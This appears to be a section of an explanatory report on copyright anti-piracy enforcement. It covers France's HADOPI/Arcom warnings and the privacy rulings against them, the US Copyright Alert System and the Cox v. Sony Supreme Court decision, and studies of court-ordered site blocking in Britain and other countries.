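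The model predicts that the risk of detection won't affect whether people who haven't yet been warned start downloading illegally, because the first detection brings only a letter, and they can then go back to the alternatives they would have used anyway. It also predicts that people who think detection is likely will download less, to delay the letter.

The survey asked people how likely HADOPI was to catch an illegal downloader. The average answer was 36%, which seems high for a scheme with so few penalties. About 68% believed that HADOPI monitored direct downloads and 37% that it monitored illegal streaming, although it monitored neither.

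In a simple comparison, people who put the risk of detection 10 percentage points higher were 1 point less likely to use peer-to-peer. But the cause might run the other way, because people who have pirated for years without a warning learn that the risk is low. The researchers therefore looked for something that made people overestimate the risk without affecting their piracy in any other way. They used the mistaken belief, held by 12% of respondents, that HADOPI could detect people swapping files on USB sticks and hard drives.

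With this correction, they found no statistically significant effect on whether people used peer-to-peer or how often. They concluded that the law had no substantial deterrent effect, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. The corrected estimate was larger than the simple one, at about 5 points less peer-to-peer use for each 10-point rise in perceived risk, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a reduction of about 11 points. Their own test also did not clearly detect the bias they were trying to correct.

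The study also could not measure whether warnings work on those who receive them, because only 3.6% of respondents had received one. Across the whole sample, the researchers found no sign that people were replacing peer-to-peer with sources that HADOPI didn't monitor, but they did find signs of this among the 41% of respondents with many friends or relatives who pirated. These people presumably hear more about other sources and which ones HADOPI can't monitor.

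### How both studies could be right

Danaher and colleagues compared France with other countries, while Arnold and colleagues compared French people with one another three years later. If the debate in 2009 had encouraged people all over France to buy music, the first comparison would show it, but the second might not, because people who thought the risk was low had heard the same debate.

Arnold and colleagues suggest that publicity about the law taught people about legal services, and that this raised iTunes sales without deterring piracy. Danaher and colleagues had thought education an unlikely cause because HADOPI's own campaigns did not begin until mid-2010. This objection is only partly convincing, because months of news coverage about music piracy could also have made people think of iTunes.

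The increase in sales may also have been too small to show up in the survey. If each new customer bought one track a week, 90,000 customers would account for all the extra tracks. That is about 1% of the 8.3 million people who used peer-to-peer illegally in 2009, or four or five of the 440 or so peer-to-peer users in the survey. A law can therefore raise sales of a product by a fifth even if nearly all pirates carry on as before.

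In *Evaluating Graduated Response* (2014), the copyright scholar Rebecca Giblin reviewed schemes in France, New Zealand, Taiwan, South Korea, Britain and Ireland, as well as a private alert system run by internet providers in the United States. Giblin found little evidence that any of them reduced infringement or enlarged the legal market. The schemes differed widely and some had barely started, so the review casts doubt on confident claims of success but does not prove that warnings never work.

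### Fewer peer-to-peer users, more pirates

Arcom is much more positive about the scheme. It told the National Assembly that the number of people using peer-to-peer illegally had fallen from 8.3 million in 2009 to 1.3 million in 2025. It also reported that 75% of subscribers warned at each stage do not reoffend.

The 75% figure depends on how often the monitors catch people who continue. The share of warned subscribers who appear to reoffend is

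observed repeat rate = share who continue × chance of catching them again

A repeat rate of 25% could mean that a quarter of the subscribers continued and the monitors caught all of them, that half continued and the monitors caught half of those, or that everyone continued and the monitors caught a quarter. People who switched to streaming also count as successes, because streaming viewers do not offer the film to others, so the monitors have no address to record.

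The 80% fall is real, but Arcom's other figures show that piracy as a whole grew in the scheme's first nine years. Peer-to-peer users made up 73% of online pirates in 2009, which implies a total of about 11.4 million. By 2018 the total was 15 million, of whom only 3.8 million still used peer-to-peer. Peer-to-peer had therefore lost about 4.5 million users, while the total number of pirates had risen by about 3.6 million. Some of the newcomers had probably just got online, and Arcom acknowledges that faster connections helped streaming and direct downloads to grow. By 2025, 80% of online pirates used these methods, up from either 23% or 39% in 2009 (the report gives both figures).

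Total piracy fell later, to 7.6 million users in 2025, but it is hard to attribute the fall to the warnings. Between 2018 and 2021 the number of people using peer-to-peer fell by 39%, while the number using illegal streaming and direct downloads fell by 28%. No warning scheme covered streaming, so something else must explain that decline, perhaps better legal services or site blocking. The same causes probably account for much of the fall in peer-to-peer. The warnings might explain the 11-point difference, but some of it could also come from people moving from peer-to-peer to streaming.

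In a 2025 survey for Arcom, 65% of people who had received warnings said they had reduced their illegal consumption, 57% said they had turned to a legal service and 50% said they had uninstalled their peer-to-peer software. These changes are self-reported and the survey had no comparison group, but at least some of the reports are probably true. Warnings may work particularly well on parents who didn't know that someone was using the family's connection for piracy.

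Other users respond by using a VPN to hide their identity. Among people who pirate and use a VPN, 31% said that a warning or a blocked website had prompted them to start using one. Sacem, the French music authors' society, estimates that 15 to 30% of the music infringements detected each day come from non-residential IP addresses, such as those of rented servers in data centres. A warning system that relies on home IP addresses can do little about these users, who are likely to be among the most committed pirates.

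The scheme also cannot detect illegal IPTV, which 11% of French internet users say they have used. Legouge (2026) reports in *La fréquentation des sites pirates chute de 70 %* that illegal IPTV is still growing while visits to pirate sites fall. Satellifacts' *Arcom : derrière la stabilité de la consommation illégale de contenus sur internet* (2026) reports that about a quarter of internet users in Arcom's 2026 survey still pirate films, sport or other works, a roughly stable share. Social media now makes pirated content easier to access.

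### The privacy rulings of 2024 and 2026

The scheme's most serious legal problem since 2009 has been its use of personal data. In 2019 La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, and three other associations challenged the decree that lets the authority store names, IP addresses and details of shared works. They argued that EU law requires an independent check before an authority can find out who was using an IP address. The Conseil d'État referred the question to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled on 30 April 2024.

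The EU court accepted most of the scheme. It ruled that a country may require internet providers to keep all their customers' IP addresses, even to investigate minor offences, as long as this cannot reveal details of people's private lives. Providers must therefore store IP addresses, customers' identities and other traffic data separately, with a secure system for linking an address to a name. A public body other than the one requesting the data must regularly check that this separation works.

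The court also allowed a copyright authority to learn a subscriber's name without prior approval, because a name alone reveals little. Repeatedly linking the same person to the works they are accused of sharing is riskier, because several titles together could suggest their religion, politics or sexuality. The authority needs permission from a court or an independent body before making a third such link. Software cannot make this decision alone, and for minor offences the reviewer must refuse if the link would allow precise conclusions about the person's private life.

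Exactly two years later, the Conseil d'État (2026) applied this ruling and found the French decree unlawful on two points. First, it did not restrict Arcom to data that providers had stored separately. The culture ministry said that the four main providers already stored data this way, but no French law required them to, and the court held that voluntary practice was not enough. Second, the decree let Arcom link a subscriber to shared works for a third time without independent permission.

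The court ordered the Prime Minister to repeal the unlawful parts. It refused the ministry's request for a 12-month delay but set no financial penalty for failing to comply. Until the government adopts new rules, Arcom may still send the first two warnings if it can establish that the internet provider stored the data separately. Arcom does not have to check this if the infringement counts as serious crime.

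The ruling therefore leaves the warnings largely intact but stops the ordinary route to a fine. La Quadrature du Net's *Hadopi law (2009–2026)* (2026) describes the graduated response as stalled because Arcom can no longer take users to court. This is fair for ordinary negligence cases, but the court did not reject graduated response in principle. The government could restore the last stage by requiring separate storage and appointing an independent reviewer. It would then have to pay for another layer of review in a scheme that already costs more per penalty than the maximum fine.

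By 10 September 2026 the Prime Minister had still not repealed the unlawful provisions on warnings, according to *Hadopi : Matignon attaqué pour n'avoir pas respecté une décision de justice* (Rees, 2026). The four associations have gone back to the Conseil d'État and asked it to force the government to act. In July, though, Parliament had approved automatic blocking of illegal sports streams during matches (Legouge, *IPTV pirate : la France adopte le blocage automatique en plein match*, 2026).

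## Making internet providers police subscribers in the United States

American film and music companies also got internet providers to warn customers who shared pirated files, but through a private agreement instead of a law like France's. They announced the agreement in 2011, and the resulting Copyright Alert System ran from February 2013 to January 2017. Copyright owners also sued providers that kept accused customers connected. A jury awarded them $1 billion in one case, but in March 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the legal theory behind the suit.

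### Six alerts and a $35 appeal

Five large providers joined the system: AT&T, Cablevision, Comcast, Time Warner Cable and Verizon. The film studios and record labels took part through their trade associations, and the two sides set up the Center for Copyright Information to oversee the system.

Grant (2014), an executive of the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), describes the procedure from the studios' side in *Voluntary Mechanisms for Addressing Online Infringement*. As in France, copyright owners or their contractors monitored peer-to-peer networks. They looked for complete films, television programmes, albums and songs, and sent the IP addresses of connections sharing them directly to the internet provider, which forwarded an alert to the home customer. The copyright owner could not learn the customer's name without a court order.

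Each customer could receive up to six alerts, of three types. The table shows each type's share of all alerts in the first ten months, according to Copyright and Technology's *Copyright Alert System Releases First Year Results* (2014).

| Alerts | Type | What happened | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | Educational | The customer received a warning and information about legal services | 72% |
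| Third and fourth | Acknowledgement | The customer had to confirm receipt | 20% |
| Fifth and sixth | Mitigation | The provider could impose a minor penalty | 8% |

The measures ranged from an email to a temporary cut in connection speed or a web page that kept appearing until the customer contacted the provider or reviewed material about copyright. Providers could not disconnect anyone under the agreement (Axhamn, 2011, *US Memorandum of Understanding on fight against online piracy*). A grace period after each alert gave customers time to secure their wireless network or talk to their children.

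Customers could appeal only after the fifth or sixth alert, and had 14 days to do so, according to the National Law Review. Appeals went to the American Arbitration Association, a private body that resolves disputes. Appealing cost $35, but the association refunded the fee to customers who won and could reduce or waive it for people in financial hardship. Customers could appeal anonymously on any of six grounds, including fair use.

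The Center for Copyright Information's *CCI Provides First Copyright Alert System Progress Report Highlighting Initial Accomplishments* (2014) reports 1.3 million alerts and only 265 appeals. Customers won 47 of these appeals, mostly by showing that someone had used their connection without permission. The Center still reported no "false positives", because in every case the monitors had correctly recorded a connection sharing a file. An alert sent to a household whose neighbour had been using its Wi-Fi therefore did not count as an error. The American system accepted unauthorised use as a defence, whereas the French scheme can fine a subscriber for failing to secure the connection.

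### Little evidence that the alerts worked

Most alerts were first or second warnings. Vitale, writing for the pro-copyright group CreativeFuture, took this as a sign that many people stopped after the first one, but the figures would look similar if many had carried on. If half of the accounts received another alert after each one, up to the limit of six, about 76% of all alerts would be educational, 19% acknowledgement and 5% mitigation. This is close to the real distribution, so perhaps half of the warned accounts were caught again within ten months. Some of the others probably stopped. The rest may have continued where the monitors couldn't see them, as in France, or received their first alert too late in the period to get a second.

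The Center's main evidence of an effect was a survey of stated intentions, in which most users said they would stop infringing immediately if they received an alert. The Center's announcement gave no figures for piracy or legal purchases before and after the alerts began. It also did not compare customers of the five providers with customers of other companies, a comparison well suited to a difference-in-differences study.

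Outside evidence was no stronger. BGR, a technology news site, reported that traffic to the world's most popular torrent site kept rising, but that site also had visitors from many countries without alerts. Giblin's sceptical review of graduated response had also covered the American alerts. *In US, New Tactics To Combat Online Copyright Infringement* (Seidenberg, 2017) quotes James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, as saying he had seen no evidence that the system "did anything useful".

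When the system closed, the Center called it a success but gave no reason for the closure, according to Next TV's *Copyright Alert System Comes to an End*. The MPAA said the alerts had stopped a significant number of users but were unlikely to change the behaviour of "hard-core, repeat infringers". It estimated that people in the United States had downloaded 981 million films and television programmes through peer-to-peer networks in 2016. Its general counsel wanted internet providers to deal with persistent infringers under their own repeat-infringer policies, according to a news report reposted in Infowarrior's *US 'Copyright Alert System' is offically dead*.

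This meant disconnecting them, which the agreement had ruled out. Annemarie Bridy, a law professor at the University of Idaho, told Seidenberg that warnings deter few people without that threat. But she also thought disconnection had become a disproportionate punishment for a few infringements, because people now relied on the internet for so much else.

### The duty to disconnect repeat infringers

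Subscribers already faced the threat of disconnection, because the safe harbour protects only providers that have "adopted and reasonably implemented" a policy for closing repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances". The statute does not specify how many accusations make someone a repeat infringer or which circumstances are appropriate. Grimmelmann said in 2017 that lawyers had been arguing over this requirement for 15 years.

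A provider that fails to meet this condition loses a defence, but does not automatically owe anyone money. The copyright owner must still prove that the provider is responsible for its customers' copying. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), American courts recognised two grounds for this. Vicarious liability applies to a company that profits directly from infringement and fails to use its power to stop it. Contributory liability applies to a company that intentionally encourages infringement. Many lower courts had extended contributory liability to companies that knew about an infringement and "materially" contributed to it, even if they had not encouraged it.

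Cox Communications, a provider with millions of customers, had not joined the alert system and used its own series of 13 warnings. In a case brought by the music company BMG, a federal court found that Cox had not seriously applied its policy against repeat infringers and had therefore forfeited the safe harbour. An appeals court agreed that Cox could not rely on the safe harbour. Other music companies could now sue Cox over the same period, knowing that it had lost its best defence.

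### The billion-dollar verdict

Sony and other music companies sued Cox in 2018, arguing that it had knowingly continued to serve customers who pirated music and had profited from their subscriptions. Over two years, Cox had received notices of 163,148 infringements and closed only 32 accounts, according to Cooley's *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement*. Many of those notices could concern the same account.

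Cox replied that an IP address identified the account but not the person who had shared the song. Its contracts prohibited infringement, and it had never advertised its service as a way to pirate music.

In 2019 the jury found Cox liable on both grounds and decided that its infringement was wilful. It awarded the music companies $1 billion for more than 10,000 works, or almost $100,000 per work, as Stohr (2026), in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*, reports. The companies did not have to show that they had lost this much. Copyright owners can choose statutory damages, which range from $750 to $30,000 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement is wilful. For 10,000 works, the possible total therefore ran from

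10,000 × $750 = $7.5 million

to

10,000 × $150,000 = $1.5 billion

A provider facing such a range has a strong reason to settle, even if it expects to win.

The appeals court threw out the $1 billion award in 2024. It held that Cox was not vicariously liable, because customers paid the same flat monthly fee whether or not they pirated anything, so Cox did not profit directly from piracy. But the court upheld the finding of contributory liability, reasoning that it was enough to supply internet access to someone while knowing that they would use it to infringe. It ordered a new trial on damages, where Cox said it could have been ordered to pay up to $1.5 billion.

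### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court agreed to review the contributory claim but declined to hear the music companies' appeal on vicarious liability. On 25 March 2026 all nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the opinion, which six others joined.

The Court held that contributory liability requires intent, which a copyright owner can prove in only two ways. One is to show that the company induced infringement by actively encouraging it. In its 2005 *Grokster* decision, the Court found such conduct by a file-sharing company that had marketed its software to users of Napster, a service known for music piracy. The other is to show that the company tailored its service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. This test comes from a 1984 case in which the Court allowed Sony to sell video recorders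 because people could use them lawfully to record a programme and watch it later.

Cox met neither test, because it had not promoted piracy and people use internet connections for many lawful purposes. Knowing that some customers would infringe did not make Cox liable, even if it knew which accounts they used. The low number of disconnections, which had been central to the music companies' case, therefore did not prove intent.

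The music companies objected that the safe harbour would have no effect if providers were free to keep serving repeat infringers. Thomas answered that the safe harbour creates defences and does not itself make anyone liable.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win because the evidence did not show that the company intended to help its customers infringe. But she thought the majority had needlessly ruled out other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting, which the Court's earlier decisions had left open. She also warned that internet providers now had little reason to comply with the safe harbour's conditions, because they no longer faced "any realistic probability" of liability for their customers' infringement.

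When asked at the hearing, Cox's own lawyer had similarly agreed that the safe harbour would not "do anything at all" if Cox won, according to Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin*. The Mass Law Blog argues that any online company can now ignore takedown notices as long as it doesn't encourage infringement or tailor its service to it.

A company will meet the conditions of a defence only if it might need that defence, even though Thomas was right that a defence does not create liability. Internet providers now seem unlikely to need this one. The Supreme Court has left almost no way to hold them contributorily liable, and the appeals court's reasoning about flat monthly fees would protect most of them from vicarious liability, although courts in other regions do not have to follow it. The Mass Law Blog's broader claim is less convincing, because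 a host that earns money directly from pirated files and could delete them may still be vicariously liable, so it still has a reason to act on notices.

### Lawsuits collapse, but notices continue

Before the Cox ruling, the threat of huge damages gave copyright owners bargaining power. Frontier Communications, another provider, settled with the major record companies in May 2025 on undisclosed terms, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Labels settle copyright suit with Frontier Communications after years-long battle*. Within a month of the ruling, the labels dropped claims for $2.6 billion against Verizon and $1.6 billion against Optimum, formerly Altice USA, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Labels Drop Copyright Suits Against Verizon, Optimum After Cox Ruling* (2026). Verizon and Cablevision, which Altice later bought, had both been partners in the alert system.

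On 6 April 2026 the Supreme Court also vacated a judgment that Grande Communications, a Texas provider, was liable for infringements of 1,403 recordings. A jury had ordered Grande to pay about $46.8 million in 2022, but an appeals court threw out those damages in October 2024. Music Business Worldwide's *After Cox ruling, record labels offer to walk away* reports that the labels offered to end the case with each side paying its own costs. Grande refused because it wanted a formal victory and reimbursement of about $4 million it said it had spent on a bond guaranteeing that it could pay the damages if its appeal failed. The labels dispute that figure.

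Grande Communications' *Letter Brief regarding Impact of Supreme Court’s Decision* (2026) shows how completely the labels had relied on the theory that the Court rejected. In closing arguments, their lawyers told the jury that the labels did not need to prove inducement or encouragement. Grande now argues that the labels cannot change their case after losing that theory.

RCN, Grande's sister company, says it faces the last remaining lawsuit of this kind against an American provider. Van der Sar reports in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels’ ‘Last’ Piracy Liability Lawsuit* that the labels filed the case in 2019 and that RCN has asked a New Jersey court to dismiss it.

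It is not yet clear whether providers now handle notices differently. Complete Music Update's *This may be the “moment” to rewrite copyright law* (2026) reports that Shira Perlmutter, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that the ruling had reduced internet companies' incentives to curb infringement. IPWatchdog's *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (2026) responds that providers and copyright owners still cooperate. Suzanne Hengl, a copyright lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, expects no major change in online enforcement. She notes that Thomas described Cox's warnings and suspensions in detail, which suggests that a company's response to notices still matters to the Court.

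Testing these predictions about incentives would require figures on how many notices providers forward and how many accounts they close, before and after March 2026. Even a provider that expects no lawsuits might keep sending warnings, because emails cost very little and help show that it does not encourage piracy. A provider loses a paying customer when it closes an account, so any change would probably appear first in the number of closures.

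### Agreement, liability or statute

The alert system and the lawsuits both relied on internet providers to act against their customers, but they treated accused households very differently. The table compares them with the French scheme, an example of what a statute can do.

| | Agreement: Copyright Alert System | Liability: before the Cox ruling | Statute: France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Each side pays its own costs, and they share the cost of education and appeals | The provider pays to process notices and risks damages | The state pays the regulator and compensates providers |
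| Who decides guilt? | Nobody, unless the household appeals to an arbitrator | The provider decides whether to disconnect, and a court may later judge the provider | A criminal court |
| What can the household do? | Appeal after the fifth alert | Complain to the provider | Comment, ask for a hearing and defend itself in court |
| What is the worst penalty? | A temporary restriction | Disconnection | A fine |

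The agreement gave households a cheap, independent appeal, but the penalties were so light that few people had much reason to appeal. The agreement also depended on the parties' consent, so they could end the system without explaining why.

Liability gave providers a much stronger reason to act, without requiring anyone to check whether the accusation was true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider earns $500 a year from a household and that keeping it connected carries a 1% chance of a $100,000 award for one song. The expected cost is

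0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000

The provider does better by disconnecting the household, even if it thinks the accusation is probably wrong. If a court ruling reduces the chance of liability to almost zero, the provider does better by keeping the customer, even if it is sure the accusation is right. Either way, its decision depends little on whether anyone in the household shared the song.

The household also has no statutory right to contest the decision, because the counter-notice procedure covers stored files, not internet connections. Providers told the Supreme Court that it was unreasonable to cut off a home, or even a hospital, because of an allegation against an unknown person. Copyright owners replied that providers controlled a crucial bottleneck and had accepted a duty to help in return for protection from damages. Some justices seemed to be looking for a middle ground, according to Bloomberg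 Government's *Music Piracy, AI Lawsuits Top 2026 Copyright Litigation Calendar*, but the final opinion did not provide one.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could define "materially contributing" to infringement, specify how much a company must know, or make some of the safe harbour's conditions compulsory. Making the repeat-infringer policy compulsory without changing its wording would still leave it unclear who counts as an infringer. A more careful statute could set the number of notices, require an independent review before disconnection, and specify who pays for the review. France's experience suggests that such a review would be affordable only if very few cases reached it.

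Perlmutter has raised the possibility of amending copyright law and expressed support for bills that would let courts order providers to block foreign piracy sites, according to ARL's *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing*. A blocking order applies to all of a provider's customers, so nobody has to identify which member of a household downloaded a film.

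## Ordering internet providers to block sites

In Britain, a copyright owner can obtain a blocking order against an internet provider that has done nothing wrong. Under section 97A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the High Court can issue an injunction against a service provider that has "actual knowledge" that someone is using its service to infringe copyright. The section implements Article 8(3) of the EU's InfoSoc Directive, according to Casemine's *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corporation & Ors v. British Telecommunications Plc*. The provider pays no damages and only has to block the site. Knowing about customers' piracy can therefore be enough for a blocking order in Britain, although it was not enough to make Cox liable in the United States.

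### The first British orders

Six film studios brought the first successful case of this kind against BT, a large internet provider. They wanted BT to block Newzbin2, an index of pirated files on Usenet, a network of discussion groups. A court had already ruled against the original Newzbin, but the site disappeared and came back abroad under a different name. According to SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement*, the studios sought to block "or at least impede" access, a lower standard than keeping everyone out.

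The studios had to show that they owned the films, that people were using BT's service to infringe their copyright, and that BT knew this. BT disputed that it knew, but the court found that it did know customers were infringing, according to the legal news site Mondaq. When judges decide whether a provider has actual knowledge, they must consider whether it has received a notice about the infringement, so a notice that removes no copies can still be useful as evidence.

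BT also argued that the order would force it to monitor all its customers, which EU law prohibits, and would restrict freedom of expression without a clear legal basis. The court rejected both arguments and considered the order proportionate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The studios' case was stronger because Newzbin2 had very little lawful use and BT had publicised its ability to prevent other abuses of its network. The High Court granted the injunction in July 2011, in *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc*. The two sides then argued over its exact wording until October.

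The next big target was The Pirate Bay, which reportedly had 3.7 million British users. In April 2012 the High Court ordered five large providers to block it, and a sixth, BT, blocked it in June, according to *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020). The six companies served about 98% of the market. By April 2015, court-ordered blocks covered more than 125 sites. In an earlier version of the study, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) note that British orders also cover a site's future addresses, although a new address works until someone notices it.

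Marcus and colleagues are critical of blocking in general but treat the British procedure as a benchmark. The copyright owner must present detailed technical evidence that the proposed method will not block more lawful content than strictly necessary. An order usually lasts two years, after which the court decides whether to renew it. Anyone the order affects can ask the court to change it.

In most of Europe the provider pays for the blocking. In 2018, however, Britain's Supreme Court ruled in *Cartier v BT*, a trade mark case, that the rights holder should normally reimburse an innocent provider. Marcus and colleagues want copyright owners elsewhere to contribute too, because an owner who pays nothing has no financial reason to leave minor sites off the list.

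### Blocking by name, by address or by content

A provider can block a site by making its DNS resolver withhold the site's address, refusing to carry traffic to that address, or examining traffic as it passes and stopping requests for the site (deep packet inspection). The table compares the three methods, mainly using the assessment by Marcus and colleagues.

| | DNS blocking | IP address blocking | Deep packet inspection |
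|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest target | A domain or subdomain | Everything at one address | A single page, if the traffic is unencrypted |
| Cost to the provider | Low | Low | High |
| What defeats it | Another resolver, a new domain name or a VPN | A new address or a VPN | Encryption or a VPN |

DNS blocking applies to a whole domain, so it suits a site devoted to piracy but not a single pirated file on a domain with many lawful pages. It is also the easiest method to avoid, since a user can switch to another resolver by changing one setting. Providers could once intercept requests to other resolvers, but encryption increasingly prevents this.

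IP address blocking is the method most likely to block unrelated sites, since tens or even hundreds of thousands of websites can share one address. It can also miss some of a pirate site's visitors, because a content delivery network may serve the site from different addresses in different places. Marcus and colleagues recommend that authorities avoid this method altogether.

Inspecting traffic can in principle distinguish one page from another, but it takes a lot of computing power and intrudes on customers' privacy. BT had reduced the amount of inspection needed with Cleanfeed, a system it built to block images of child abuse. Cleanfeed diverts only the traffic going to suspect IP addresses and checks which page the user requested. Most websites now encrypt their traffic, which hides the requested page from the provider and removes much of the advantage of inspection.

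Every method also has staff costs, because someone at the provider has to receive each list, enter the addresses, check that the block works and answer complaints from customers and website owners.

### Blocks of 1, 19 and 53 sites

Danaher and colleagues studied how British users responded to the blocking of The Pirate Bay in May 2012, 19 video piracy sites in November 2013 and 53 more in November 2014. Their data came from a market research company that pays people to let software record their browsing on a PC. The company asked not to be named because the subject was piracy.

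For the 2014 block, the researchers had monthly records for 24,620 people from August 2014 to February 2015, although many joined or left the panel during that time. The records cover visits to the blocked sites, other piracy sites, VPN sites and paid streaming services such as Netflix. A visit is one continuous session, so opening Netflix and watching a film counts as one visit.

As in the study of MegafilmesHD in Brazil, the researchers compared people by how much they had used the blocked sites beforehand. About 74% of the panel had not used them at all, while the 122 heaviest users had averaged 85 visits a month. If the block pushed people towards legal services, use of those services should have risen most among the people who had visited the blocked sites most. In simplified form, the model for the months after the block is

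log(expected visits) = person's usual level + change common to everyone + *b* × earlier monthly visits to the blocked sites

For paid streaming services, the researchers estimated *b* at 0.0104. For someone who had made ten visits a month to the blocked sites, this gives

e^(0.0104 × 10) ≈ 1.11

or 11% more visits to legal services than the person would otherwise have made. The average increase for everyone who had used the blocked sites was 7%. When the researchers kept only people with records for all seven months, *b* rose to 0.0169 and the average increase to 12%. The "7% to 12%" that people often quote is therefore a pair of estimates from two samples, not a margin of error.

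The increase was small in absolute terms. Affected users made 2.37 visits a month to paid services after the block. The block accounted for between 0.155 and 0.253 visits a month, or one extra viewing session every four to six months. The researchers calculated that this would add up to between 0.9 and 1.5 million sessions a month across Great Britain.

They also looked for new subscribers among people who had not visited a paid service in the three months before the block. People who had used the blocked sites more heavily were more likely to start visiting a paid service repeatedly. The researchers estimated that the block produced 44,000 to 60,000 extra subscribers, compared with the 1.9 million that Netflix gained in Britain between 2014 and 2015. At Netflix's prices then, £6.99 to £9.99, the extra subscribers would have paid £0.3 million to £0.6 million a month. The estimate leaves out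 existing customers who would have cancelled without the block. It also relies on repeated visits as a sign of payment, because the data do not record purchases.

### What happened to piracy

Visits to the 53 sites fell by 88%. More surprisingly, visits to unblocked piracy sites also fell. The 122 heaviest users of the blocked sites cut their visits to other piracy sites from 179 a month to 62, while people who had barely used the blocked sites increased theirs slightly.

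Danaher and colleagues conclude that the block reduced piracy elsewhere, but they do not say by how much, because heavy users had already begun to visit other piracy sites less before the block. Another weakness of the comparison is that people who pirate unusually heavily for three months will on average pirate less in the next three, even without a block. Checking for earlier trends would not necessarily reveal this, because the researchers grouped people by their average use over all the months before the block. This problem affects the finding on legal services less, because they did not group people by legal use.

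For the 2012 and 2013 blocks, the company would release only totals for ten groups of users, each with at least 200 people. The researchers used the same approach, with these results:

| | The Pirate Bay, 2012 | 19 sites, 2013 | 53 sites, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the blocked sites | Fell by 80–95% | Fell by 80–90% | Fell by 88% |
| Visits to other piracy sites | Rose at torrent sites, no clear change at cyberlockers | Fell at cyberlockers, no fall at torrent sites | Fell |
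| Visits to VPN sites | Rose | Rose | No clear change |
| Visits to paid streaming services | No lasting change | Rose by 8% | Rose by 7–12% |

After the Pirate Bay block, visits to other torrent sites rose by 28% among the heaviest users and fell by 24% among the lightest. This is good evidence of displacement, but it doesn't show that every lost visit moved elsewhere. The heaviest users made about 220 fewer visits a month per person to The Pirate Bay and only about 22 more to other torrent sites. Some of the missing visits may have gone to proxy sites, which give access to a blocked site through another address, if the company didn't count proxies as piracy sites. The 2018 version of the study reports a small reduction in total piracy.

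The result for 19 sites is less certain than the one for 53. With only ten groups, a more cautious test gives an 8% probability of such a large change in legal use arising by chance, above the usual 5% limit. The 2018 version estimated that legal use rose by 11%, not 8%. Both versions found an increase, but its exact size depends on choices about the data and the model.

### Why blocking more sites might help

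Danaher and colleagues consider two reasons why blocking several sites might work better than blocking one. People who lose all their usual sites have to find a new one, learn how it works and risk downloading malware, so a familiar legal service becomes more attractive. Blocking many sites might also discourage piracy in general by convincing people that enforcement has become serious.

In 2013, visits fell at cyberlockers but not at torrent sites. If the blocks had discouraged piracy in general, visits should have fallen at all kinds of piracy sites. Some of the blocked sites were linking sites, which had helped people find files on cyberlockers but not on torrent sites. The researchers therefore think the added effort of searching and learning is the more likely explanation.

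An invented example shows how this cost could rise suddenly. Suppose there are 20 piracy sites, and each user knows three of them, chosen at random. If providers block *n* sites, the share of users who lose all three is

n(n − 1)(n − 2) / (20 × 19 × 18)

If there were 20 piracy sites and each user knew three of them at random, blocking one site would still leave every user with at least two they knew. Blocking ten would leave only about 11% of users without a site they knew, while blocking 19 would leave 85% without one. In reality, most people know the same few popular sites, so providers could achieve the same effect with fewer blocks.

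The explanation is plausible, but better legal services could also account for part of the difference between the 2012 result and the later ones, and the British data can't separate their effect from that of the number of sites blocked. Netflix launched in Britain in January 2012, four months before the Pirate Bay block, when few people used any paid streaming service. By late 2013, someone who lost a favourite piracy site had a much better-known legal alternative.

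In the 2018 version, the researchers found that the blocks had the greatest influence on moderate users, who were not yet committed to either piracy or legal services, and less influence on heavy pirates.

### The Dutch Pirate Bay block

Courts in the Netherlands also ordered providers to block The Pirate Bay. Poort, Leenheer and colleagues studied the effects in *Baywatch* (2014), using a consumer survey and BitTorrent monitoring, and found no reduction in the share of the Dutch population downloading from illegal sources.

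About 27 to 28% of people had downloaded illegally in the past year or intended to, and 70 to 72% of this group did not respond to the block. The rest, about 8% of the population, included people who said they downloaded less or had stopped. But others started downloading, and some who had stopped went back to it. Poort told TorrentFreak (2014) that getting around the block required no more knowledge than downloading illegally. New proxies also appeared faster than regulators could deal with them.

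The Dutch results largely agree with the British results for blocking a single site, but the two studies measured different things. The Dutch figures would still count someone who cut back from 20 films a month to five as an illegal downloader. The Dutch study is therefore strong evidence that the block did not make many people give up piracy for good, but weaker evidence about how much they pirated.

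A Dutch appeals court later overturned the blocking order as disproportionate. After a ruling by the EU Court of Justice, the Dutch courts reinstated it with stricter limits.

### Less piracy without more customers

Reis, Godinho de Matos and Ferreira studied DNS blocks in an unnamed country, which TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* suggests is Portugal. A telecoms company gave them data on a random sample of 100,000 subscribers. Unlike a browsing panel, the data covered each household's internet traffic, television viewing and spending on films.

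After the blocks, BitTorrent users uploaded and downloaded less, with no noticeable rebound. But these households did not spend significantly more on legal films or television, and they watched only slightly more TV. Uploads fell more than downloads, which could mean some people had switched to pirate streaming. Searches for "VPN", "proxy" and "DNS" jumped when the blocks began and returned to normal within a few months, perhaps because people who wanted to get around the blocks had found a way.

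Streaming services such as Netflix were not yet widely available or used in the country, which supports the idea that people will move to legal services only if those services are good enough. TorrentFreak's *‘Piracy Shield’ Fails to Convert Pirates to Paying Subscribers, Data Suggest* similarly reports that blocking in Italy may have reduced illegal viewing of live sport without bringing in more subscribers.

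### India and Brazil

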